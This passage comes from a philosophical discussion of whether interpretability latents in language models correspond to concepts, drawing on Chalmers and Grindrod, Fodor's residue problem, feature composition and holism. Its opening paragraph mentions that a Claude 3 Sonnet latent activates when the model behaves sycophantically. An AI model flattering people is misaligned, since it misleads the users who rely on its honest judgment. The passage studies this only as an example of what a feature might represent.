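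Chalmers gives another reason not to equate latents with concepts. In Claude 3 Sonnet, one latent is active when the model is sycophantic. A person can flatter someone without thinking about flattery, or even without having the concept, so the latent may indicate sycophantic behavior rather than a representation of sycophancy. Other latents might correspond to whole propositions, such as that some code is unsafe, or to attitudes, such as uncertainty. Chalmers concludes that "feature" is a safer word than "concept", though he thinks many latents, including those for Rwanda and the Golden Gate Bridge, may well correspond to concepts.

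### The residue problem

In 1963, Fodor and Jerrold Katz defended the idea that word meanings have simpler meanings as parts, but Fodor later argued against it. Grindrod takes up one of his later objections, which concerns what is left of a meaning when we remove a part. Everything red is coloured, so COLOURED looks like part of the meaning of "red". The rest of the meaning would then be whatever distinguishes red from other colours, but it's hard to say what that could mean on its own. If it applies only to red things, it is already enough to pick them out, and the part COLOURED is redundant.

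Grindrod thinks the problem gets worse if meanings are made of features with different strengths. We would have to make sense of a meaning just like that of "king" but with half as much "royal", even though being royal doesn't seem to come in degrees. He leaves the problem open.

A defender of feature composition can reply, as Grindrod suggests, that earlier attempts at definition may have failed because they treated each part as simply present or absent, whereas a feature can contribute by degrees. Features also come from huge amounts of real text, which makes them a new kind of evidence about which meanings are basic.

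On the residue, a defender of the feature composition view could deny that every part of a meaning has to be a complete meaning. In "3:47", the "47" is part of the time, even though it doesn't pick out a time of day without the hour. Similarly, a direction that distinguishes red from green might mean something only for a thing that has a colour. Half a unit of "royal" makes sense if strength measures confidence, since a text can leave it uncertain whether someone is royal, but it makes less sense if strength measures how royal someone is. These replies keep the view possible, but they don't explain why so few of the latents in Grindrod's samples look like parts of anything.

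Grindrod prefers *holism*, the view that words get their meanings from their relations to other words. He would add features to the same network of similarities as words, treating them as units of meaning alongside words rather than ingredients of them. But holism doesn't follow from the failure of feature composition. As he acknowledges, a flat list of separately labelled latents also resembles atomism, the view that each unit has its meaning independently of the others.

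The residue problem doesn't arise for "red apple" in the way it does for "red". Taking RED out of RED APPLE leaves APPLE, which is itself a meaning, and Fodor held that RED APPLE has both as parts. Grindrod's argument is mainly about whether single words have simpler meanings inside them, so it could be right even if "red apple" has the parts it appears to have.

Phrases also allow a better test of whether a latent is part of a meaning or more like a strip of paper cut from the middle of a printed word, whose removal doesn't leave a more general word. If "red" and "apple" are parts of what a vector for "red apple" means, then a model without the "red" latent's contribution should still correctly identify the thing as a fruit that grows on trees, but should only be able to guess its colour.
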